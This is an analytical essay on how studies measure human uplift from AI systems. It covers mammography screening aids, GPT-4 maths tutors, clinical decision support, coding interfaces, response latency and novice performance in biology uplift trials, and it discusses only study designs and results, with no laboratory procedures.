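In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first computer aid for reading mammograms. Over the next few years, seven of 43 mammography facilities in three American states adopted one commercial product. Specificity at those seven then fell from 90.2 to 87.2 per cent, and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4 to 84.0 per cent, but this could easily have been chance, since only 156 of the mammograms read with the aid belonged to women who turned out to have cancer. The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20.

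Those radiologists mostly read film, and many were new to the software. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) repeated the comparison with digital images and a much larger sample. Between 2003 and 2009, 271 American radiologists had read about 626,000 mammograms, using an aid for roughly four-fifths of them. Sensitivity was 85.3 per cent with the aid and 87.3 per cent without it. Specificity was 91.6 and 91.4 per cent respectively, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the aid made no difference.

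Neither comparison was randomised, so the places that bought the software may have differed from the others in ways that the researchers couldn't adjust for. Lehman and colleagues partly addressed this by looking at 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without the software. Their sensitivity was lower with it (83.3 per cent) than without it (89.6 per cent), though the researchers advise caution about a result from a subgroup. The radiologists may have done worse because they came to rely on the software's marks. In an earlier experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, radiologists were less likely to judge a visible abnormality suspicious if the program hadn't marked it.

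Laboratory tests on selected mammograms showed that the aids could, on their own, mark a high proportion of cancers. Lehman and colleagues estimate that in the clinic, on optimistic assumptions, a radiologist might find one extra cancer per 1,000 women and would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to do so. By 2008 American radiologists were nevertheless using such aids for 74 per cent of screening mammograms in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. This shows why the first premise is attractive. Tests of the software alone gave the wrong impression, and researchers discovered this by measuring what radiologists achieved with it, without needing to know how it worked.

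*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports more favourable results from CADET II, a trial that randomised 31,057 women at three centres in England. In much of Europe two radiologists read each mammogram, and the trial tested whether one radiologist with an aid could do as well as two without. For 28 out of every 30 women, staff used both methods on the same mammogram. Reading an X-ray image doesn't change it, so this design largely avoids the usual problem that nobody can observe both potential outcomes.

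Of 227 cancers, two radiologists found 199 and one radiologist with the aid found 198. The aided radiologist called back 3.9 per cent of women for further tests, compared with 3.4 per cent for the two radiologists.

If two readers do better than one, as the trial's background suggests, then the aid must have helped the single reader in England. A similar aid apparently did nothing for the radiologists in Lehman and colleagues' American study. Both groups had aids from the older generation, so the change to deep learning can't explain the difference. The explanation could be the American study's observational design, the switch from film to digital images, or how the two groups of radiologists worked. Whatever the reason, uplift from the same broad kind of software seems to have varied between settings.

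#### The MASAI trial

MASAI, short for Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence, is a Swedish trial of Transpara, a commercial program. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* says the program is based on a convolutional neural network, a common deep-learning design for images. Transpara gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. In the AI arm, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. They could see the scores and, in the higher-risk images, marks on suspicious areas. In the control arm, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

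The researchers have published their results in stages. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the interim analysis, which covered the first 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, which fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). The false-positive rate was 1.5 per cent in both arms. A position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, gives later figures of 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29 per cent when calculated from the unrounded rates. It also reports that radiologists had 44 per cent less reading work with AI.

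The main endpoint took longer because it was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening round or within two years. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 1.76 in the control arm, among nearly 106,000 women in total. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to show that AI support was no more than 20 per cent worse than the usual method. The upper end of the confidence interval, 18 per cent worse, is just inside that limit, so the trial met its goal, but it didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI (80.5 per cent, compared with 73.8 per cent without;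 p = 0.031), and specificity was 98.5 per cent in both arms.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the endpoint. Radiologists with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. Together, the two kinds total about 8.0 diagnosed cancers per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 6.8 in the control arm. Random assignment should have made the true number of cancers about equal, so most of the extra ones were probably cancers that would otherwise have been diagnosed after the two years or would never have caused harm. The position paper leans towards a real benefit, since most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

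Sensitivity rises in both cases, because it is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the number of all cancers diagnosed (6.4 out of 7.95 in the AI arm). Researchers can score all of these endpoints without looking inside the software, but they still have to decide which one measures what they care about.

#### Why the trials don't isolate the architecture

| | Lehman and colleagues | CADET II | MASAI |
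|---|---|---|---|
| Aid | Older generation | Older generation | Deep learning |
| Design | Observational | Randomised, with both methods used on most mammograms | Randomised |
| Reading with the aid | A radiologist checks the program's marks | One radiologist checks the program's marks | The program's score decides whether one or two radiologists read, and they see its scores and marks |
| Reading without the aid | No computer aid | Two radiologists | Two radiologists |
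| Sensitivity with the aid | 85.3% | 87.2% | 80.5% |
| Sensitivity without the aid | 87.3% | 87.7% | 73.8% |

The aid lowered sensitivity by 2 points in the American study and by half a point in CADET II, but raised it by nearly 7 points in MASAI. Deep learning probably deserves a good deal of the credit for the improvement, but the studies can't show how much because so much else changed at the same time.

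The most important change was to the radiologists' work. With the older aids, a radiologist looked at the image and then decided what to make of the marks. In MASAI, the software's output also determined how much human attention each mammogram got, and radiologists could see the risk score as they read. According to Medical Device Network, a trade news site, the researchers think seeing the score may have introduced a "beneficial bias" by making radiologists less likely to raise a false alarm about a low-risk image or overlook something in a high-risk one. A trial of the same network without the scores on display might have given a different result.

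The comparison groups differed as well. A single radiologist with an aid has to do much better to match two colleagues than to match one. The studies also measured sensitivity differently. Lehman and colleagues counted cancers diagnosed within 12 months of the mammogram, or before the next one if that came sooner, while the MASAI researchers followed women for up to two years. Longer follow-up reveals more missed cancers, so it lowers sensitivity even if the radiologists are equally good. The American radiologists raised false alarms about more than 8 per cent of women without cancer, compared with 1.5 per cent in Sweden, and flagging more women tends to catch more cancers. The Swedish sensitivity of 80.5 per cent therefore isn't evidence that radiologists with deep learning do worse than the Americans did with the older aids.

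"AI-supported screening" covers different treatments even among the newer programs. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a program on past mammograms. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. The newer version gave the top risk score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found by screening, and the older one to 87.1 per cent. For interval cancers the two were almost equal, at 44.5 and 45.0 per cent. In a clinic that followed the MASAI procedure, installing the update would change which women's mammograms a second radiologist read.

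The study also found that the newer version's standalone accuracy was very close to that of three other AI models on data from the Norwegian screening programme, with all of them scoring between 0.921 and 0.928 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. It concluded that standalone accuracy may be reaching a plateau, and that the remaining problem may be how best to combine AI with radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one way to combine them, used in another trial, ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results, and the AI acted as an independent third reader that could send a case to a joint discussion.

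To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would have to test an older aid and a deep-learning one in the same clinics, with the same radiologists and follow-up. They could test each program under two procedures, one that uses it only to mark suspicious areas and another that also uses it to decide how many radiologists should read the image. Comparing the programs within each procedure would separate the effect of the software from the effect of the procedure.

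Even that trial might understate what the new architecture contributed. An older aid that put two to four false marks on the average mammogram would probably have been very bad at identifying the women who needed only one radiologist. The Swedish procedure makes sense because the newer software can sort images by risk. If a better design makes a better procedure possible, it is reasonable to count the procedure's benefit as part of the design's. A hospital choosing between the two combinations of software and procedure would want to know the combined effect, but an engineer testing whether the network itself was better would need to hold the procedure fixed.

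## How the interface changes the result when the model stays the same

The mammography studies couldn't separate the effect of the software from the effect of the working procedure because both had changed. Other researchers have kept the model the same and changed its instructions, the window people type into, or the point at which people consult it. If uplift changes in such an experiment, a difference in architecture can't be the cause.

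### Two maths tutors built on GPT-4

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested two maths tutors built on GPT-4. GPT Base worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, while GPT Tutor had extra instructions meant to protect learning. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the experiment. Nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students then worked through practice problems with GPT Base, GPT Tutor, or only their books and notes, depending on their class. Finally, everyone took an exam on very similar problems without help.

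On the practice problems, the control arm averaged 28 marks out of 100. GPT Base added 14 marks and GPT Tutor added 36, so the measured uplift from GPT-4 at this school depended on which interface students used.

In the exam, the control arm averaged 32 marks. Students who had practised with GPT Base scored 5 marks lower, and those who had practised with GPT Tutor scored about the same as the control arm.

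The researchers varied the model's instructions, which neither group could see, and not, strictly speaking, the interface. Both groups used the same model through the same chat window. GPT Base received the current problem and an instruction to act as a tutor. GPT Tutor also received a correct solution, a list of common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints and not the answer. In the broad sense of "architecture", which includes such instructions, these were two different AI systems.

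The correct solutions mattered a lot because GPT-4 often got these problems wrong. When the researchers sent GPT Base the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", it was right only 51 per cent of the time. Their regression suggests that these errors explain most of the gap in practice marks between GPT Base and GPT Tutor. On a problem that GPT Base always got right, GPT Base added about 36 marks and GPT Tutor about 34.

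The errors don't seem to explain the exam results, though. Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a crutch, asking it for solutions they should have worked out themselves. If so, the solutions in GPT Tutor's instructions raised the practice marks, and the rule about giving hints protected the exam marks. The experiment can't confirm this because it added the solutions and the rule at the same time.

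Most uplift studies score work that people do with the AI system, like the practice problems. This is the right endpoint for misuse, because someone misusing the chatbot would still have it during the dangerous part. A school would care more about the exam, which students took without the chatbot, and might conclude that ordinary GPT-4 did harm.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a better result for off-the-shelf AI. They randomly assigned undergraduates to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay with or without it, then tested them without AI immediately and a week later. Access raised test scores, and a smaller gain remained after a week. The gain lasted for students who had used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. This fits the crutch explanation, but students seem to have chosen how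 to use the AI, so this comparison wasn't randomised.

The Hechinger Report, an American education news site, describes an experiment in which all the students had the same AI tutor. The tutor was meant not to give away answers. Researchers randomly gave half of the students a fixed sequence of problems, from easy to hard, and gave the rest a sequence whose difficulty kept adjusting to how they were doing. Students with the adjusted sequence did better on the final exam.

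Changing the model may sometimes matter less than changing the interface. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between AI platforms or between model versions. It tentatively suggests that this is because the platforms share an underlying architecture. Alternatively, the studies may have used the models in such different ways that any difference between the models was hidden. If changing the instructions can raise one model's uplift from 14 marks to 36, a comparison of studies that ignores instructions will have trouble detecting a modest improvement in the model.

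### Before or after the doctor's own opinion

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, changed the order in which doctors and AI considered a case. They randomised 70 American doctors between two ways of working with a customised version of GPT-4. In the AI-first arm, doctors gave the system the case and could use its analysis from the start. In the AI-second arm, doctors wrote their own answers using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. It replied with its own analysis and a summary of where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor's, and the doctors could then revise their answers. Graders who didn't know which arm each doctor was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for them and the proposed next steps.

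Doctors averaged 85 per cent in the AI-first arm and 82 per cent in the AI-second arm. The difference was not significant, and the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from about 2 points in favour of AI-second to 8 points in favour of AI-first. AI-first doctors scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer a doctor would act on. That result was significant (p = 0.026), but it was one of several secondary outcomes, so it needs to be replicated.

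The trial had no separate control arm. Its baseline of 75 per cent came from the answers that AI-second doctors wrote before consulting the AI. Some of their later improvement may therefore have come from looking at the case a second time, which can help even without AI.

The order also changed the AI's advice. Its instructions told it to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view, but it doesn't seem to have done so. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48 per cent of AI-second cases, where it had seen the doctor's answers, and in 3 per cent of AI-first cases, where it hadn't. The same model can give different output when people's way of working changes what they send it. Here, the change made the AI less useful as a second opinion when it repeated the doctor's own ideas.

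The researchers had previously run a trial with the same cases and scoring, in which doctors used an unmodified language model and did not improve significantly. Doctors without AI scored about the same in both trials (74 and 75 per cent), as did the AI on its own (medians of 92 and 89.5 per cent). Everett and colleagues conclude that customising the system for collaboration can produce uplift even when the model's own ability hasn't changed.

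They are probably right, but doctors weren't randomised between the two trials. In the earlier one, 32 per cent had never used generative AI, compared with 8 per cent in the later one. A facilitator in the later trial also showed everyone how to paste the whole case into the system. The model scores about 90 per cent by itself, so getting doctors to give it the full case might help more than an elaborate summary of agreements and disagreements.

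### Chat, autocomplete and ordinary buttons

Programmers can ask a language model questions in a chat window or let it suggest the next lines of code as they type. For *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a website to test both interfaces with 243 programmers, mostly computer science students. Each participant had 35 minutes to solve as many short problems as possible, with one kind of help or none. The models are long out of date, but few studies have compared both interfaces across several models.

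Programmers without AI took an average of 400 seconds per problem. Those with GPT-3.5 took 78 seconds less, a significant difference, and those with the smallest model took 10 seconds more. For any given model, programmers performed about equally well with chat and with autocomplete, but they rated chat as much more helpful. A company that chose an interface based on users' preferences would therefore have picked chat, even though programmers were not meaningfully faster with it.

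The study doesn't show that the two interfaces are equivalent. It had only 39 people in the control arm and about 25 to 35 in each other condition, so it could have missed a sizeable difference. The model also wasn't quite the same across interfaces. Mozannar and colleagues used a different variant from the same family for each one, because autocomplete works best with a model that simply continues a text, while chat needs one trained further to hold a conversation.

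Smaller design choices also affected how people used the help. Participants were between 3 and 10 times as likely to accept a suggestion they had asked for as one that appeared automatically. They complained that unrequested suggestions interrupted their thinking, and many said the model lacked context about the task. The designers had deliberately limited that context by giving the model the problem description only if the programmer typed it in. They wanted to imitate real work, where a programmer's intentions are in her head, but an interface that included the description automatically might have produced more uplift from the same models.

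*Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using a website for managing posts and user accounts. Seventy-three students did 16 small jobs, such as creating a post or deleting a user. Some had only the site's buttons and forms, some could also ask an AI assistant to do the job, and some were told to rely on the assistant as much as possible. The assistant used the same model throughout.

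Students with the assistant clicked and scrolled much less but did not finish significantly faster. The time they saved on clicking may have gone into writing requests, waiting for replies and checking the results, which all counted toward their completion time. An uplift study of this system would find a benefit if it measured effort but might find none if it measured speed. The researchers assigned students to groups in rotation as they registered, which is weaker than random assignment, though there is no obvious reason why every third student to register would be unusually quick.

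The jobs were also easy to do by hand. Clicking a delete button takes a couple of seconds, so an assistant can save little time. The effect of an interface, like that of a model, varies with the task. A harder task could favour the assistant much more and change how the interface affects the result.

### A pilot in a real laboratory

In biology, the interface has to work for someone who may be wearing gloves and looking at an unfamiliar machine. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The researchers randomly gave five of them ChatGPT's o1 model and the internet, and the other five the internet alone. Everyone attempted a common, harmless procedure that took about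 three days.

Three of the five people with AI finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without had finished. A test of the final product confirmed success for three people with AI and two without.

These numbers are far too small to show uplift. If four of the ten would have finished first time with or without AI, splitting the ten at random into two groups of five would still give one group at least two more finishers than the other about half the time. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, sometimes by helping them write a prompt, so the results partly reflect the specialists' help. The researchers claim only that the pilot is consistent with uplift.

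While designing the study, the researchers first gave volunteers a version of ChatGPT that could see, listen and talk, expecting beginners to find spoken and visual instructions easier to follow than text. Most volunteers found it distracting. They disliked the voice, the AI interrupted them with questions, and they had difficulty pointing the camera at their work. The AI also repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Volunteers generally ended up relying on the text.

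The researchers then switched to o1 with text prompts, which seemed to solve these problems, although participants complained that its answers were too long and slowed them down. Because the switch changed both the model and the interface, we can't tell how much each contributed. The imaginary red button seems to have been a model error and the awkward camera an interface problem. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that changing the interface alone could raise or lower uplift, which is plausible given what they saw, but they didn't test it.

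They still expect that sight and speech will be essential to an AI laboratory assistant. If so, a study that used text because today's voice and video are clumsy could understate how much a later system would help the same beginner.

### What a designer can't choose

Designers could have changed nearly everything in these experiments without changing the model. They decided whether the AI gave hints or answers, whether it responded before or after the doctor, and whether it offered suggestions unasked. Other features depend on the underlying system. A designer can't make a slow system answer quickly, or give useful camera access to a model that accepts only text.

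Response time is easy to study because researchers can delay a fast system's answers. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, did this with GPT-4o and 240 people recruited online. Participants completed three short writing tasks, such as inventing a slogan or advising a colleague, and waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of every reply. The rest of the reply always appeared at the same speed. The researchers chose 20 seconds partly because a model that reasons before answering can take about that long.

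How long the system took to answer made no detectable difference to how people used it, including how many messages they sent and how much they copied. But people who waited only 2 seconds rated the answers less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited longer did, though the same model wrote them all. Many participants took a delay as a sign that the AI was thinking, while some became frustrated or began to doubt its reliability.

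These results suggest that delays of this size would have little effect on most uplift studies. A participant who sends 20 messages in an hour loses 6 minutes if each reply starts after 20 seconds instead of 2. But Tan and colleagues studied behaviour and opinions, not the quality of the finished work. If people think slow answers are more thoughtful, they might also check them less carefully, and whether that helps or hurts them would depend on whether the answers are right.

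Delays do much more harm in other interfaces. Tan and colleagues cite an experiment on interactive charts in which adding half a second to every action made people explore less of the data and notice less in it. People expect a chart to move as they drag it, but they expect to wait after sending a message. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports that slow replies from a virtual character made it seem less responsive, and that most participants would use the fastest version but not the slowest. The same network delay might therefore hardly matter in a chat window but ruin a system meant for live conversation.

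New designs could change how answers arrive and how people take turns with the system, as well as the wait for the first word. With most of today's chatbots, a person can start reading an answer while the rest arrives. A diffusion language model instead refines a whole passage over several rounds, and might present a long answer all at once. A voice model that listens while it talks can be interrupted halfway through a bad suggestion. Tan and colleagues kept the speed of the text constant and used ordinary turns, so their findings don't show how either change would affect people's work.

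Designers can work around some of a model's limits, for example by adding speech recognition to one that reads only text or a database of notes to one with limited memory. These additions are imperfect substitutes for built-in abilities. Speech recognition transcribes the words "I think it's working" but may lose the doubt in the speaker's voice, and a database helps only if the system retrieves the right note.

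Taking abilities away from a system is much easier than adding them. Researchers can delay a fast system's responses, switch off its camera or delete its memory. The simplest way to make two systems comparable is therefore to limit both to what the weaker one can do.

### One interface for every system

If interfaces have such large effects, researchers could give every system the same one. All participants would have the same window, instructions and time limit, and only the model would change. Any difference in uplift between two systems, beyond chance, would then be due to the models.

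The RealHumanEval website lets other researchers connect a new model and test it with the same editor and problems. But Mozannar and colleagues say the website lacks some features of commercial products such as GitHub Copilot, so their study may underestimate how much those products help. The website also offers two forms of assistance, autocomplete and chat, which required different variants of each model. A standard interface with only one form would have been unfair to the variants made for the other.

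Giving every system the same interface makes a comparison consistent, but the choice of interface can still skew the result. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) tests AI agents without human users and compares two ways for a model to operate the same tools. The first is MCP, a protocol that presents tools as a structured list of functions, and the second is a command line, where the model types commands as a programmer would. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 with MCP and 56.7 with the command line. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the same model scored 64.4 with MCP and 59.5 with the command line.

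The direction of the effect also varied between models. A laboratory that adopted either interface as its standard would therefore favour some models on some tasks, and might not know which. People can work around an awkward interface more easily than software can, so the effects in human studies could be smaller. The two trials with doctors suggest that they can still be large. With plain chat as the standard, GPT-4 would have shown no significant uplift on cases where a differently designed system later appeared to give 7 to 10 points.

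The interface's effect on results is a serious problem for safety testing. Once a company sells access to a model, other people, including attackers, can write new instructions for it and build new interfaces around it. They could therefore achieve more with the model, even if people scored low using the researchers' standard interface.

The alternative is to test each system as its developer deploys it. A system built for voice then keeps its microphone, a system built for long projects keeps its memory, and the test measures what customers get. But it can't separate the model's effect from that of the rest of the product. If the Turkish school had bought GPT Base and GPT Tutor from two companies that kept their models secret, it might well have assumed that GPT Tutor's company had the better model. A company could also raise its system's uplift by hiring a better designer, and that uplift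 would be real but wouldn't be evidence that the model had improved.

Testing with a standard interface seems better for finding out whether a new model caused a gain, while testing the deployed system seems better for deciding whether a particular release is safe. Neither method predicts well what people will do with a model after someone improves the interface.

Researchers could test both models in both interfaces, but they would need many more participants. To detect a 10-point difference between the interfaces in one model's advantage over the other, they would need about 400 people in each of four arms, or roughly 1,600 in total, compared with about 400 in total for a simple two-arm study. The larger sample is needed because the result is a difference between two differences, and chance affects all four averages.

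A study needs fewer participants if each person uses both interfaces. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) uses this design to compare two tools in which people plan work together with a language model. The tools looked similar and differed mainly in how people could edit a plan, so that a more attractive screen wouldn't account for the result. The disadvantage of this design is that people learn from their first session, and what they learn may help them more if they start with one interface than with the other.

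Researchers could test a new kind of system at lower cost by having a few people try it in several interfaces, then running the full trial with the one that worked best. Each system would get a fair test without four full arms. But the result would depend on how hard the researchers had looked for a good interface. They would probably find one sooner for a chatbot than for a system nobody had used before, because they have had years of practice with chatbots.

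## How participants' skill with the system enters the result

Participants have had years of practice with chatbots too. Many of today's participants have probably learned that a chatbot answers better when they give it the whole problem, and that it can sound confident when it is wrong. Both lessons are part of elicitation skill. A baker who asks for a cake recipe without mentioning that she has no oven will get a useless answer even from an excellent model. She also needs to know enough about cakes to recognize the mistake if the recipe calls for a cup of salt.

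Every uplift result partly reflects participants' skill with the system. This can distort comparisons between systems if people are better at using some than others. Skill with one system may not carry over to another, and some systems may require much less skill.

The gap between what a model knows and what a beginner can get from it has been studied most closely in biology. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But nobody knew whether a novice with o3 could do laboratory work they could not do before.

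### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, an American research nonprofit, ran a trial to test whether language models help novices with laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory, working out for themselves how to do a series of tasks. The control arm had the internet, and the AI arm also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Before randomisation, everyone took a four-hour course in using language models.

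The main endpoint was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI managed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. With so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.)

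The results for the separate tasks are slightly more favourable to AI. Active Site reports that 69 per cent of the AI arm and 55 per cent of the control arm succeeded at growing cells. The figures were 18 and 12 per cent for producing the virus, and 16 and 18 per cent for assembling DNA. None of these differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence, and estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. Their 95 per cent credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, which means that their statistical model gives a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies in that range. They decided on the pooled analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

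The AI arm was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent tests would give, because anyone who reached the fifth step of a task had already passed the first four. A few strong participants could therefore put one arm ahead at every step. The data suggest a modest benefit and make a very large one unlikely, at least for these people with these models.

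#### Did the participants use the models badly?

Hong and colleagues think poor elicitation may partly explain the result. The heaviest users used 1.4 million tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes), while others used almost none. Two-fifths of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although the models could examine images and much of the work was visual. Participants got useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but struggled to get correct advice about assembling DNA.

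Heavier use of the models didn't predict success at growing cells, the only task for which the researchers tested this. If skill were the problem, one might expect heavier users to have learned how to use the models and to have done better. But the estimate was very uncertain. The odds ratio was 1.39, where anything above 1 means that heavier users did better, and the confidence interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73. The test could easily have missed a considerable benefit from heavier use.

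How much someone uses a model is also a poor measure of their skill with it. Someone who asks twenty vague questions uses more tokens than someone who asks one good question, and a participant whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask for help. Researchers didn't randomise how much people used the models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of use from the reasons for it.

Participants in the AI arm had weeks to improve. Unlike people in a one-afternoon study, they could try the AI's advice, see what happened and ask again the next day. Yet they thought the models less helpful in week 8 than in week 2, while people in the control arm became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both arms rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Perhaps novices could learn some of what they needed more easily by watching someone do it, which would have limited how much better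 prompts could help.

### Similar models on a computer

The results were very different when novices worked on biology problems at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* covers many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between AI and the internet alone. Another 47, with scientific backgrounds and programming experience, did longer coding tasks, each with AI or without it. Time limits ranged from 1.5 to 13 hours.

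Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, roughly three and a half times as high. The paper says that AI made them 4.16 times as accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 28 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without, while experts without AI scored 22 per cent.

The models often scored higher on their own than novices with access to them did. On a test of molecular biology methods, the models alone scored 49 per cent and the novices scored 25 per cent. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical research questions, the models scored 60 per cent and the novices 42 per cent. A novice who pasted each question into a good model and copied the answer would probably have beaten the average participant.

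Most participants tried to check the models' answers. Checking is usually sensible, but a novice who can't tell right answers from wrong ones may replace a correct answer with an incorrect one. *LLM Novice Uplift* reports that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Participants also had to decide which model to believe, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models.

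Standalone models weren't always ahead. On a test about working with human pathogens, novices with AI and models alone both averaged 41 per cent. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of very hard questions, novices with AI scored 28 per cent, while the best model alone scored 21 per cent. The researchers think this shows the value of going back and forth with a model on open-ended questions. That may be true, but some participants had also found questions from the test online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

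Press reports can make the gap between models and their users look larger than it was in the study. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives the novices' score of 28 per cent on the virology test alongside scores of 55 to 61 per cent for the latest models working alone. The novices had access to models from mid-2025, so some of that gap comes from the newer models rather than the users' lack of skill. Measuring what users failed to get from a model requires comparing their score with the score of the same model working alone.

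### Why skill can't explain the whole contrast

Some of the people at computers had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts. But the two studies differed in almost everything except the models, so we can't conclude that the people at computers were simply better at using AI.

| | Laboratory trial | Computer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices, half of them from biological fields | 10 people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds and 47 from scientific ones |
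| Assignment | Random, to one arm for eight weeks | The 10 alternated between conditions; the 47 each worked in one |
| Working time | Up to 156 hours in total | Up to 13 hours for a task |
| What counted as success | Three physical results that passed a test | Usually a correct answer |
| Success without AI | 6.6% | About 5% |
| Success with AI | 5.2% | Just over 17% |

The most obvious difference is the task. To answer a multiple-choice question, a participant needs only a correct answer from the model. In the laboratory, she must also understand the advice and carry it out by hand, and a single mistake can ruin days of work. The laboratory endpoint was also stricter, because someone who succeeded at only two of the core tasks counted as a failure.

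Even within the computer study, uplift varied widely between tasks. In one coding exercise, people with scientific backgrounds scored 78 per cent with AI and 17 per cent without. On a long virology problem, people from the same group scored 53 per cent with AI and 58 per cent without. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that problem, which probably removed much of AI's advantage. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the result harder to interpret. Still, the difference between the tasks is a much more plausible explanation than a sudden loss of elicitation skill.

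Skill may also have meant different things in the two settings. Deferring to the models seems to have helped people answer questions at a computer, but in the laboratory it could be disastrous on tasks where the models were often wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A skilled user knows when to trust a system, which depends on both the system and the task. Researchers can't measure that ability by counting prompts, or by testing people on one system and assuming the result holds for another.

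### Wrong advice or badly asked questions?

A later analysis of the laboratory trial's records, by RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, shows how hard it is to tell how much of a failure is due to the model and how much to its user. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports the analysis, which concentrated on the DNA assembly task. Before doing any practical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method of joining them. A model could in principle solve that part from written information alone.

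The analysts checked the final attempt of each of the 77 people in the AI arm and found that 29 had used a workable method and combination of materials. Twelve of them finished the task, a success rate of 41 per cent at the practical stage. The original coding had implied a rate of 21 per cent, because it counted all 56 people who had requested the right materials as having reached that stage. Many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and their notebooks showed that they had then used those.

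That makes lack of manual skill a less convincing explanation for the poor results. It doesn't show that the other 48 participants would have had a 41 per cent chance with better advice, because people who chose well may also have been more careful at the bench. It also doesn't show that AI made anyone better at choosing. To test that, researchers would need the same count for the control arm, which had a slightly higher success rate on this task.

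Rodriguez and colleagues attribute much of the bad advice to the models, while Hong and colleagues describe participants who had trouble eliciting accurate answers. Both explanations can apply to the same conversation. Suppose a participant pastes in half the necessary information and asks which pieces to use, and a weak model replies with a guess where a better one would have requested the rest. The participant's poor prompt is partly responsible for the failure, but it would have done little harm with the better model.

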